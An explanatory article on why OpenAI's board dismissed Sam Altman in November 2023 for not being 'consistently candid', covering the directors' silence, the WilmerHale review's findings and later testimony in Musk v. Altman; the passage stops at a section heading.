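# How OpenAI's former directors explained the charge that Sam Altman was "not consistently candid"

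## What did OpenAI's board say when it removed Sam Altman?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board gave no examples. Within five days nearly all of the staff had threatened to leave and the board had agreed to take Altman back. Only one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him kept a seat. Two of those who left, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, publicly explained their reasons in May 2024. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, disputed their account, and the dispute later came up in court.

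### A nonprofit board in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a still hypothetical AI that could do most of the work people do, would benefit all of humanity. The research turned out to need billions of dollars, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money.

Under the terms OpenAI (2019) announced, the nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Investors could earn only up to a fixed limit, 100 times their money in the first round, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with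 the mission.

At that point the company had around 100 employees and planned to focus on research, "not commercial products". By late 2023 it had about 770 employees, sold ChatGPT subscriptions, and charged businesses for access to its models, and Microsoft had pledged to invest as much as $13 billion. The board's legal duty had not changed. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, told senators that each director had to act to further the mission, that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors", and that Microsoft had no seat on the board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has since become a foundation that controls a public benefit corporation, under an arrangement announced in October 2025.

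Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *OpenAI's alignment problem*, published in the technology newsletter Platformer the week of Altman's removal, pointed out that the departure of LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman in March had left the board with three insiders and three outsiders.

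The three independent directors and Sutskever voted to remove Altman. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove a director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting, so four of the six votes were enough.

A board like this appoints the chief executive but doesn't run the company, so it relies on what the chief executive chooses to report for most of what happens below that level. Sutskever and Brockman worked at OpenAI and could see a good deal for themselves, but the independent directors mostly could not. If Altman left something out, they might learn of it late, by accident or never, and until they did, they could hardly judge whether it served the mission. The board's complaint about candor was therefore about whether it could do its job at all.

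### Two sentences of accusation

The board explained Altman's removal in two sentences of *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023), a statement of about a page published on 17 November. It said that a "deliberative review process" had led it to conclude that he was not consistently candid with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", and that it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. Much of the statement is about Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board made interim chief executive, and about the nonprofit's history and purpose.

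The board claimed that it had examined the matter with some care, that Altman had been less than open with the directors, and that this had hindered their work. Its complaint was that he had failed the directors, rather than customers, investors or the public. It named no incident, date or subject, so a reader could not tell whether the trouble concerned money, safety, products or people. Nor did the board explain who had carried out the review, how long it had taken, or whether Altman had had a chance to answer.

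The board's statement also left open how serious the lack of candor was, and a good part of the later dispute is about that. Suppose a builder is renovating a house for a woman who lives abroad, and he finds damp in the cellar. If he doesn't mention it, he is withholding something she would want to know. If she asks how the cellar is coming along and he truthfully replies that the new floor looks splendid, he is misleading her, because he knows she will think the cellar is sound. If she asks whether there is any damp and he says no, he is lying, because he knows that is false.

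In all three cases, the owner could fairly complain that her builder was "not consistently candid", and she would be making decisions about her house without knowing about the damp. "Candid" means open as well as truthful, so a person can fail to be candid without saying anything false. "Not consistently" means only that the lapses happened at least some of the time. The clause about hindering the board narrows the meaning slightly by ruling out trivial omissions, but withholding a fact can hinder a board just as lying can.

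A chief executive accused of lying can defend himself by showing that everything he said was true, but that would not answer a charge of withholding information.

Over the following days, other people at the company made the charge look milder, in remarks collected by Platformer. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the decision was not a response to "malfeasance" or to anything in OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security and privacy practices. He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed on the Sunday as its second interim chief executive, wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". Neither man had taken part in the vote, so both were giving second-hand accounts of the board's reasons. Their accounts also leave open the possibility that the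 board lost trust in Altman because of what he told it about safety, even if it had no particular disagreement with him over safety policy.

Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, explained it to staff with a different emphasis. He suggested that it was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits everyone. Some employees took this to mean that the board thought the company was moving too fast.

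Outsiders offered their own explanations. In *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, the legal scholars Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) concluded that the board had fired Altman because he was not cautious enough, though they granted that the details were sketchy. They mentioned his reported search for money for an AI chip venture and a rumored research advance known as Q*, about which some researchers had reportedly written to the board. They acknowledged a weakness in the Q* theory. Because Sutskever was both chief scientist and a director, it is hard to see how the whole board could have been unaware of OpenAI's research. The November statement does not mention the chip venture or Q*, and it contains no criticism of Altman's caution or of the pace of research.

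### From dismissal to return, 17 to 22 November

The board dismissed Altman on a Friday, at about noon in California, and announced it publicly minutes after telling him. It also removed Brockman as chairman and as a director. The board said Brockman would stay at the company, but he resigned within hours.

Executives and investors spent the weekend pressing the directors to reverse their decision. On Sunday Altman returned to OpenAI's offices for talks. The directors refused to reinstate him and replaced Murati, who had been interim chief executive for two days, with Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Nadella (2023) then announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

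On Monday 20 November, employees published a letter to the board, which the technology site Neowin printed in full in *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI, and that they might leave "imminently" unless the board met their terms. They wanted Altman and Brockman reinstated, and they wanted all the current directors to resign after appointing two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". Taylor was a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd was a former congressman who had once sat on OpenAI's board.

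The employees also wrote in the letter that OpenAI's executives had asked many times for specific facts, but that the directors had "never provided any written evidence". They added that the board had told the executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Most of the employees had not attended the conversations they described.

Nearly 500 people had signed when Neowin printed the letter. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed by the end of Monday. Sutskever, who was one of them, wrote that morning, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," though he did not withdraw the accusation. The signatures are strong evidence that the staff wanted Altman back and thought the directors had handled his removal badly, but hardly any of the signatories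 could know what he had told the board, so the letter is poor evidence about whether he had been candid.

Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo resisted Altman's return through Monday, while investors explored legal action to force it. By Tuesday night they had relented. Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported on 22 November that OpenAI had announced an "agreement in principle" for his return, with a new initial board of Taylor as chair, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo.

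Neither side got everything it wanted in the settlement. The staff had wanted every director gone, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) reports that the new board agreed, as part of the deal, to investigate the dismissal and the reasons for it. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. As Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, later noted in a letter to Altman, OpenAI had thus replaced three of the four directors who voted against him.

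Altman formally returned to his post on 29 November. In messages to the company that day, he and Taylor confirmed the new board, the promised independent review, and a non-voting observer seat for Microsoft. Altman thanked Toner and McCauley for "investing a huge amount of effort" in reaching a solution, and wrote that he had no ill will toward Sutskever. On 8 December, Taylor added that he and Summers had formed a committee to oversee the review and had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. D'Angelo, the only remaining director who had voted for the dismissal, was not on the committee.

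### Later explanations and replies

The November statement remained the board's only formal account of its reasons for almost four months. The main public explanations and replies came later:

- **8 March 2024.** OpenAI published a summary of the outside review by WilmerHale, which found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". He rejoined the board.
- **May 2024.** Toner and McCauley defended the decision in The Economist, and Toner gave examples on a podcast. Taylor replied that, according to the review, concerns about product safety or security had not been the basis for the decision.
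- **2025.** Lawyers took depositions, meaning testimony under oath before a trial, in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company and its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose.
- **7 May 2026.** The jury in that case, sitting in Oakland, California, heard two former board members on Altman's firing and on the board's concerns about his honesty, as reported by Swift (2026), in *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims*.
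- **12 May 2026.** Altman answered questions about his honesty under oath. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*.
- **18 May 2026.** The jury found for OpenAI and its leaders because Musk had sued too late. It did not have to decide whether Altman had been candid with his board.

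## Why did the directors give no specifics at the time?

The directors withheld details during three periods, for different reasons. Until 17 November they hid their deliberations from nearly everyone. Over the next five days they defended the dismissal but would not give examples of what had led to it. From December 2023 to May 2024 Toner spoke about it publicly, but only in general terms. Toner herself has explained the secrecy before the vote, but the best-known explanation for the silence during the crisis comes from a reporter, and the explanation for the later months comes mostly from a podcast host.

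### Secrecy before the vote

In *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, an episode of The TED AI Show released on 28 May 2024, Toner said that she and the other three directors had talked intensively for several weeks and concluded that OpenAI needed a different chief executive. They believed that if Altman had "any inkling" of this, he would "pull out all the stops" to undermine the board before it could act. So they told "essentially almost no one" in advance, apart from their lawyers.

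This fear was reasonable. Altman and Brockman held two of the board's six seats and would probably vote against his removal, so the other four directors all had to agree. If Altman had persuaded one of them to vote with him, the vote would have tied three to three and failed.

Toner also believed that Altman had already tried to remove a director who was watching him too closely. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) published extracts from her deposition, in which she described an email Altman sent to the board in April 2023. He wrote that D'Angelo had too great a conflict of interest and seemed to need to step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran a chatbot service called Poe on models bought from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had recently agreed that a conflict was unacceptable only if a director was closely involved with a company training its own advanced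 models, which Quora was not doing. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become a more active director. That is her reading of their motives, and a chief executive could sincerely worry about a director who was also a customer and did business with his rivals.

Secrecy also limited what the directors could find out. Toner confirmed in testimony that neither Altman nor Brockman had been able to give his side of the story, as reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*, The Verge's running coverage of the trial (Field and Lopatto, 2026). The board also had not pulled their personnel files or consulted Microsoft, the other investors or customers. Almost any of these steps would have revealed the plan to more people. But skipping them meant that the directors were about to accuse Altman publicly without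 having given him a chance to answer, which must have made it harder to put details in writing.

The fear that Altman would block the vote could justify the directors' silence only until about noon on the Friday, when he learned of the vote.

### No examples during the five days

That evening Brockman posted that the board had asked Altman to join a video meeting at noon, without Brockman, where Sutskever told him he was out (Fortune, 2023). Altman described the conversation under oath in May 2026, as reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He said the directors would tell him only that he had not been consistently candid, and that they were not going to get into why. When he learned that they planned to announce his removal in a blog post, he warned them that the company would be in turmoil and called the plan "a terrible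 way" to carry out their decision. They replied that it was too late to stop.

Altman was a defendant when he gave this account, and he stood to benefit if the board looked careless. Still, his account fits the other evidence. The November statement gave just as little detail, and employees complained in their letter that executives who asked for facts had never received written evidence.

In a further statement on Sunday, the board blamed Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" for undermining its ability to supervise the company (quoted in Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). The statement was a little blunter than Friday's but still named no incident. Murati texted Nadella at Microsoft that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning the new statement.

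By then the executives were losing patience. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, reconstructed the weekend from insiders' accounts for her book *The Optimist* (2025). DeepLearning.AI's summary of an excerpt, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes.

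According to Hagey, the directors were reluctant to give specifics because they were protecting Murati. In a passage quoted by Reece (2025), a blogger, she writes that the board "felt they couldn't divulge" that Murati had supplied some of the most detailed evidence of Altman's failings as a manager. They had counted on Murati to keep employees calm while they looked for a permanent chief executive, but she was leading the revolt instead. Hagey is a reporter describing what the directors felt, and no director has put it in quite those terms.

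Toner's sworn testimony supports part of it. According to Field, she said Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati was best placed to do that, but Murati "seemed totally uninterested in telling her team" that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

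If Toner and Hagey are both right, the board was keeping Murati's part confidential while hoping she would reveal it herself, and Murati was waiting for the board to make its own case. Meanwhile, nobody was explaining the decision to the staff.

The directors' silence was supposedly meant to protect Murati, but she criticized them for it. In deposition testimony reported by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*, she said that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent about the firing. She wanted Altman back and thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

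### How far does protecting Murati explain it?

Protecting a source is a good reason to leave out examples that would have pointed to her. Most of the examples would not have, so it does not explain why the directors left those out.

McCauley agreed in her deposition, which Heath also quotes, that at least six matters had counted against Altman. Four of them concerned the directors' own dealings with him:

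- The board had failed to agree on a new director with expertise in AI safety, and McCauley's questioner put it to her that Altman had dragged his feet.
- He had said that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, when it had not approved them all.
- He had not told the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He had claimed that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, which McCauley denied saying.

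The fifth was a test of GPT-4 in India that Microsoft ran without the required safety review and that Altman had not disclosed. People at both OpenAI and Microsoft must have known about it. The sixth, the only one that rested on screenshots, was Altman's alleged claim that the legal department had excused a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, from safety review. By Hagey's account, he made that claim to Murati.

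The directors could therefore have described several incidents without identifying her. They needed no outside witness for the one about Toner's seat, because Altman had made the claim to Sutskever and McCauley could say it was false. Both Sutskever and McCauley had voted for the dismissal.

However, a statement limited to such incidents would have left out much of what finally persuaded the board. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the directors' own. Without the executives' evidence, the public would have read only grievances that were months or even a year old, and would have asked why the board acted when it did.

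Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has followed the affair closely and believes Altman deserved to be fired, raises a simpler objection in *OpenAI #12* (2025). He accepts that the board may have felt unable to name Murati in public, but points out that this "doesn't explain why they couldn't say this to Murati herself". On his reading of Hagey, the directors asked Murati to take over the company without telling her why they had removed Altman.

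But text messages shown at the trial suggest that the directors did eventually explain themselves to Murati. At around 2:30 on Monday morning, more than two days after the announcement, she told Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. If Mowshowitz is right about the Friday, they briefed their most important ally only after she had begun working for Altman's return.

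Legal advice is another possible reason. Toner confirmed on The TED AI Show that the board's lawyers knew of the plan, but she did not say there that they had advised the directors to withhold examples. This is a guess, though a natural one, because a public accusation of lying can bring a defamation suit and lawyers tend to prefer short statements.

### What Toner said while the review was open

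Toner first tried to correct the record when she left the board. She wrote on X that the decision had been about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that, despite speculation, the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

Toner said a little more in an interview published by the Wall Street Journal on 7 December 2023. Robison (2023) reported its main points the same day in the Fortune article *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident...*. Toner said the aim had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". She said the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, but would not discuss the details.

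Unnamed sources told the Journal that Toner and Altman had clashed often since she joined the board in 2021. According to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI," says Helen Toner*, people familiar with the situation also backed up a story that he had tried to get her removed by playing directors off against one another. So by early December at least one concrete allegation was public, but it came from anonymous sources and not from anyone who had voted.

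In the interview, Toner also explained the most damaging remark in the employees' letter, that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". She said she was answering an OpenAI lawyer, who had told her that the dismissal might bring the company down and that unless she resigned immediately she would be in breach of her fiduciary duties, a director's legal obligations to the organisation. She called the warning an "intimidation tactic". According to The Decoder, she meant that the nonprofit's mission did not "by definition" require the for-profit company to succeed.

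The disagreement was about what the directors were supposed to protect. At OpenAI their first duty was to the mission, whereas the lawyer's argument assumes it was to keep the business alive. The trustees of a charity for the elderly might one day have to close its care home because they can no longer run it safely, and a trustee who points this out is not proposing to close it. Toner was likewise stating a principle, and her reply agreed with what OpenAI had told its investors when it set up the company in 2019.

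It was still a terrible thing for frightened employees to hear. They didn't know about the lawyer's threat, and the directors hadn't told them what Altman had done, so they saw only a board that seemed unconcerned about destroying their company. Toner said on the podcast that the directors hadn't wanted the company to collapse either. Their behaviour supports her account, since they gave up their demand for a new chief executive within five days.

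The podcast's host, Bilawal Sidhu, told listeners that an internal investigation was still under way when Toner held back the details in December, and that "she was advised to keep mum". He did not say who had advised her. Toner's own post about the episode, reproduced by Fortune (2024), is consistent with his account. She described the episode as her first long interview "since the OpenAI investigation closed".

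A witness has good reason to stay quiet during an open inquiry, because publishing her account may influence what other witnesses remember, and critics could accuse her of trying to steer the result. But OpenAI announced the end of the outside review on 8 March 2024, and the podcast appeared more than eleven weeks later. Toner said she had recorded it "a few weeks" before its release, so the delay was shorter than the release date suggests, but she still recorded it after the review had ended.

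Even once she was free to speak, she said, "I can't share all the examples." She said she could share the story about her seat on the board because the press had already covered it widely. This suggests that some duty of confidentiality outlasted the review, though she did not say what it was.

### Could the board have prepared a better explanation?

Mowshowitz's broader criticism is that the directors prepared too little. They had been discussing the dismissal for weeks without a leak, and their lawyers already knew, so they had time to draft a clear statement and ask the executives who had complained to put their complaints on record. They had also kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to fight it. Yet they began with almost nothing to show the people whose support they would need.

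His first suggestion is hard to dispute, since four directors and their lawyers could have written a statement without involving anyone else. Asking the executives for statements was riskier. Toner said on the podcast that the executives had not previously felt comfortable telling the board about their experiences with Altman, and that people at OpenAI feared he would retaliate against them. If the directors had asked for formal, attributable complaints, the executives would have realized that a dismissal was close, and one nervous executive could have revealed the plan.

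A detailed public statement would also have been risky, because it would have let Altman answer the incidents one at a time. Toner said that he could always produce an "innocuous sounding explanation" for any single incident, and that the problem was how they accumulated over years. His 2026 testimony shows how he might have responded. Lopatto and Field report that he was asked about the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that carried the company's name but legally belonged to him. He told the jury that he had held it only temporarily, for tax reasons, and had never received any money from it. Readers who found that convincing might well have dismissed the next incident too.

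The directors also needed Microsoft, their largest investor, to stay calm, especially that day. Publishing the India episode would have meant accusing it of skipping a safety review. Describing the executives' complaints would have revealed that the new interim chief executive had informed on Altman, just as she was taking over from him.

The directors could still have privately briefed the senior executives, who were threatening to resign. They could have described two or three incidents they had witnessed themselves and asked the executives to keep the details confidential. The details might have leaked, but by Sunday a leak could have done the board little further harm.

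While the directors gave no specifics, other people supplied their own explanations. Fortune (2023) reported that speculation about what Altman had done was already "rife" on X on the first day. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors were hearing that Altman and Brockman had been phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Her account is secondhand, so it is weak evidence of the exact words, but it does show that the directors knew a rival account was spreading while they withheld specifics.

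Toner's account of the staff revolt points to the same problem. She said employees heard early on that either Altman would return immediately with a new board of his choosing or the company would be destroyed. Some were about to make a lot of money from a planned sale of their shares, and others loved their teams or feared for their jobs. Employees could easily see what they might lose if Altman stayed away, but they couldn't judge how his return might harm the company because the board had not told them what he was supposed to have done.

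More detail might not have saved the decision, though. Murati and Sutskever probably knew the case against Altman better than anyone else on the staff. She had supplied evidence, and he had set out his concerns in a 52-page memo to the independent directors. But both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and Murati's name came first. Sutskever testified that he changed his mind "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed", a reason unrelated to whether the accusations were true.

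But Sutskever gave way only on the Monday, when most of his colleagues were already threatening to leave. An explanation on Friday afternoon would have reached employees before they had committed to Altman's return, and before a rumour of a coup had become the only detailed account they had heard. By Monday, they would have weighed any examples of what Altman had told the board against a job offer from Microsoft.

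## What did the outside review find, and how was it done?

The law firm WilmerHale spent three months examining Altman's dismissal. It concluded that the directors were free to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. OpenAI published these conclusions on 8 March 2024 in a six-paragraph summary that mentioned no specific incident, and said it would release nothing more. Two years later, journalists reported that WilmerHale had delivered its findings orally and that there was no written report.

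### Who carried out the review

The outgoing directors made an inquiry a condition of leaving the board, according to Ronan Farrow, who spent a year and a half investigating Altman and OpenAI for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz. Farrow discussed their work in April 2026 in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*.

On 29 November 2023, Altman told staff that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would oversee the review. But nine days later, Taylor announced a special committee of only himself and Summers. He didn't explain why D'Angelo was left out. The likely reason is that WilmerHale would be examining D'Angelo's own conduct.

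Taylor and Summers had taken no part in the dismissal, but they had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. The employees had asked for Taylor by name in their letter, and Farrow describes both men as directors whom Altman "helped install". The committee had to advise the board on whether to stand by the rehiring, and advising against it would have meant undoing the deal that gave them their seats.

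Taylor also had a business reason to want good relations with OpenAI. His new company, Sierra, ran chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. None of this shows that anyone steered the result. With only three members at the time, the board would have had to appoint more before it could form a committee with no ties to the events of November.

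The committee interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, two senior partners in WilmerHale's New York office. Sahni, a former federal prosecutor, was about to become the firm's managing partner, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023).

Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that companies like to give such inquiries to law firms because attorney-client privilege covers what the lawyers find. The client, in this case the special committee, can therefore usually keep the findings from courts and opponents and decide how much to make public.

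James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, thought the inquiry would help the new board make credible decisions. Simon Gaugush, another former federal prosecutor, said it felt "more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees.

According to OpenAI, WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with members of the old board, executives, the old board's advisers and other witnesses. It briefed the special committee several times during the review. OpenAI said the committee gave the lawyers the "resources and authority necessary" for a comprehensive review, and that many employees cooperated. The company did not name the witnesses or say whether employees could speak in confidence.

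### What WilmerHale found

WilmerHale's basic finding was that "a breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman had led to the events of 17 November. Nobody disputes this, but it doesn't settle who was to blame, since a board can lose trust in a chief executive because he has deceived it or because the directors have misjudged him. Taylor told reporters that day that the breakdown was between the board and "Sam and Greg", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), whereas OpenAI's summary named only Altman.

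WilmerHale also examined the November statement and concluded that it "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", meaning that the directors had dismissed Altman for the reasons they gave. This is probably the finding that helps them most, because it counts against every theory that they were hiding their real motive, including the early speculation about Q* and the chip venture.

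But WilmerHale could confirm the directors' reasons without deciding whether they were right about Altman. Suppose the woman with the damp cellar dismisses her builder and tells the neighbours that she could no longer rely on him to keep her informed. A surveyor could read all her letters and confirm that this was her real reason without inspecting the cellar.

The directors had also written in November that they had followed a "deliberative review process". They had deliberated, but WilmerHale found that they had acted "on an abridged timeframe", without a full inquiry, and without warning the people most affected or giving Altman a chance to respond. This seems at odds with its view that the statement was accurate, unless WilmerHale was vouching only for the board's account of its decision and reasons, not of its procedure.

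WilmerHale accepted that the directors had meant well. It found that they believed dismissing Altman would "mitigate internal management challenges" and did not expect it to destabilize the company. Taylor told reporters that the board had "acted in good faith", a phrase that does not appear in the published summary. In November the directors had complained only about what Altman told the board, but WilmerHale evidently concluded that they had also been worried about how he ran the company.

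Another finding, which Taylor would later use in his reply to Toner and McCauley, concerned what had not motivated the directors. According to WilmerHale, their decision did not arise from concerns about any of the following:

- product safety or security;
- the pace of development;
- OpenAI's finances;
- OpenAI's statements to investors, customers or business partners.

Lightcap had told employees much the same in the days after the dismissal, before any inquiry had begun. The finding is about the directors' motives; OpenAI did not report that WilmerHale had inspected its safety practices or accounts and found them sound. The list covers statements to investors, customers and partners, but not statements to the board, which were the subject of the accusation.

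WilmerHale concluded that the board had "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible with anything from mild evasiveness to serious deception. A board can generally replace a chief executive whenever it thinks the organisation would be better off with someone else, so it can stay within its discretion even if its reasons are poor. And conduct has to be very bad before a board has no choice but to dismiss. A board may dismiss a chief executive who deceived it, but it may also keep him because nobody else can do the job.

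WilmerHale could have found that Altman lied to the board and still concluded that his conduct did not mandate removal. OpenAI did not explain what would have mandated it, and a board can keep a chief executive it has caught lying. The conclusion is decent evidence that WilmerHale found nothing as serious as fraud, since the committee could hardly have expressed "full confidence" in Altman if it had. It is much weaker evidence about the less dramatic behaviour that the directors complained of.

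The summary includes no finding on whether the accusation was true. OpenAI did not report whether WilmerHale thought Altman had withheld information from the directors, misled them or lied to them. The lawyers had looked into "management and governance issues" that people had brought to the old board, and into others that they identified themselves, but OpenAI did not list any of these issues.

### The new board's decision and D'Angelo's vote

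The special committee recommended that the board endorse the rehiring of Altman and Brockman. Taylor announced that the directors had "unanimously concluded" that the two were the right leaders for OpenAI, and Altman got his board seat back. The same day, OpenAI announced three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart.

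The unanimous vote is less impressive than it sounds, because the board had consisted of only D'Angelo and the two committee members, Taylor and Summers. Unless the newcomers also voted, D'Angelo was the only other person who agreed. His support does count for something, since he had voted to dismiss Altman less than four months earlier and had heard the original complaints first-hand.

D'Angelo's vote suggests that by March he thought Altman was acceptable as OpenAI's chief executive. It was not a retraction, because in November he had to decide whether the board could rely on what Altman told it. By March he knew that nearly all the staff had threatened to leave over the dismissal, and he was asked to endorse a rehiring he had already accepted once. He could have thought Altman less than candid both times and still have voted as he did.

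It's also uncertain how much D'Angelo knew of WilmerHale's evidence. OpenAI wrote that the board had acted on "the record developed by WilmerHale", but it mentioned briefings only to the special committee, which D'Angelo wasn't on.

The board also adopted new governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, created a committee on mission and strategy, and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. OpenAI did not link these changes to any finding. But Toner later said that executives had not felt comfortable telling the board about their experiences with Altman, a problem the hotline addresses.

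Altman told reporters he was "pleased this whole thing is over" and complained that "people with an agenda" had been leaking information to harm the company. He also apologized for a dispute with a former director, which he said he could have handled "with more grace and care". The apology was the closest OpenAI or its leaders came that day to conceding that one of the directors might have had a legitimate grievance.

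### Toner and McCauley's response

The two former directors responded the same day in a joint statement on X, quoted in Axios' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024). They repeated what they had told the investigators, that "deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable". They wished the new board and the employees success, urged the board to uphold the mission, and called accountability "paramount" in a company building something as potentially world-changing as AGI.

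This was much stronger language than the board had used in November, since deception means misleading or lying, not just withholding information. Toner and McCauley did not quite say that Altman had been deceptive. They phrased the sentence as a principle and let readers draw the conclusion.

If the former directors who made the statement told the investigators what they say they did, WilmerHale heard a complaint about deception from at least two of the four people who had voted for the dismissal. OpenAI did not repeat that complaint in the summary or report that WilmerHale had rejected it.

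### Findings without a written report

In March 2024, OpenAI referred to WilmerHale's work as a review and mentioned findings, a record and briefings, but never a report. Reporters assumed that the law firm had produced one. OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, wrote that the lawyers had submitted their report that day and that OpenAI had not published it. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald wrote that OpenAI "did not release the full report". OpenAI confirmed to Axios that it would reveal nothing beyond its announcement.

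In April 2026 Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that no written report existed. Farrow told The Verge they had confirmed that WilmerHale's findings were "kept to oral briefings", and that the public received only an 800-word press release. He said many of the legal experts he spoke to found this extraordinary, and contrasted it with WilmerHale's investigations of the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, which produced published reports hundreds of pages long.

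The contrast with Enron and WorldCom is a little unfair to OpenAI. Those were listed companies that had collapsed amid accounting fraud, and the public had a strong claim to know how. OpenAI was a private company investigating a dispute between its chief executive and its board. But it was controlled by a charity whose declared beneficiary was humanity, and its new board had promised an independent review partly to restore trust. Employees had reason to expect more than six paragraphs. *OpenAI #16*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a New Yorker passage reporting that many current and former employees were shocked by how little OpenAI disclosed.

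Lawyers can reasonably defend keeping such findings secret. De Bretteville told Bloomberg Law, while the review was still under way, that publicizing the findings of an internal investigation is generally not in a company's interest. Published findings help anyone who wants to sue, and even a confidential document can leak. Witnesses may also speak more freely if they don't expect their words to appear in the press.

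Most of these reasons, though, are better reasons for keeping a report private than for not writing one. The special committee could have received a privileged report and kept it confidential. Oral briefings make a leak even less likely, but they leave later directors with only the attendees' memories to consult. Park had warned in the same article that if OpenAI were secretive, "it would seem like they have something to hide", and the company's critics drew that conclusion.

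### The dispute over who heard the findings

Because there was no document to read, a director could learn WilmerHale's findings only from the lawyers or from someone they had briefed. Farrow and Marantz therefore asked Altman whether anyone besides Taylor and Summers had received the oral briefing. Altman said he believed all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had. A person "with direct knowledge of the situation" told the reporters that this was "an absolute, outright lie".

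Farrow said that Altman's claim appeared to be untrue, but added that "perhaps he was misinformed". That caution is fair, because Altman was stating a belief about briefings on his own conduct, which he may well not have attended, and the person who contradicted him was anonymous. Any of the directors concerned could settle the question by saying publicly whether WilmerHale briefed them.

If Altman was wrong, directors have been supervising him knowing only what the public could read on OpenAI's website about the conclusions of an expensive inquiry into his honesty. Some board members seem to have been troubled by this. They told the reporters that continuing questions about the review's integrity might lead to what one of them called "a need for another investigation".

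### Was the inquiry too narrow?

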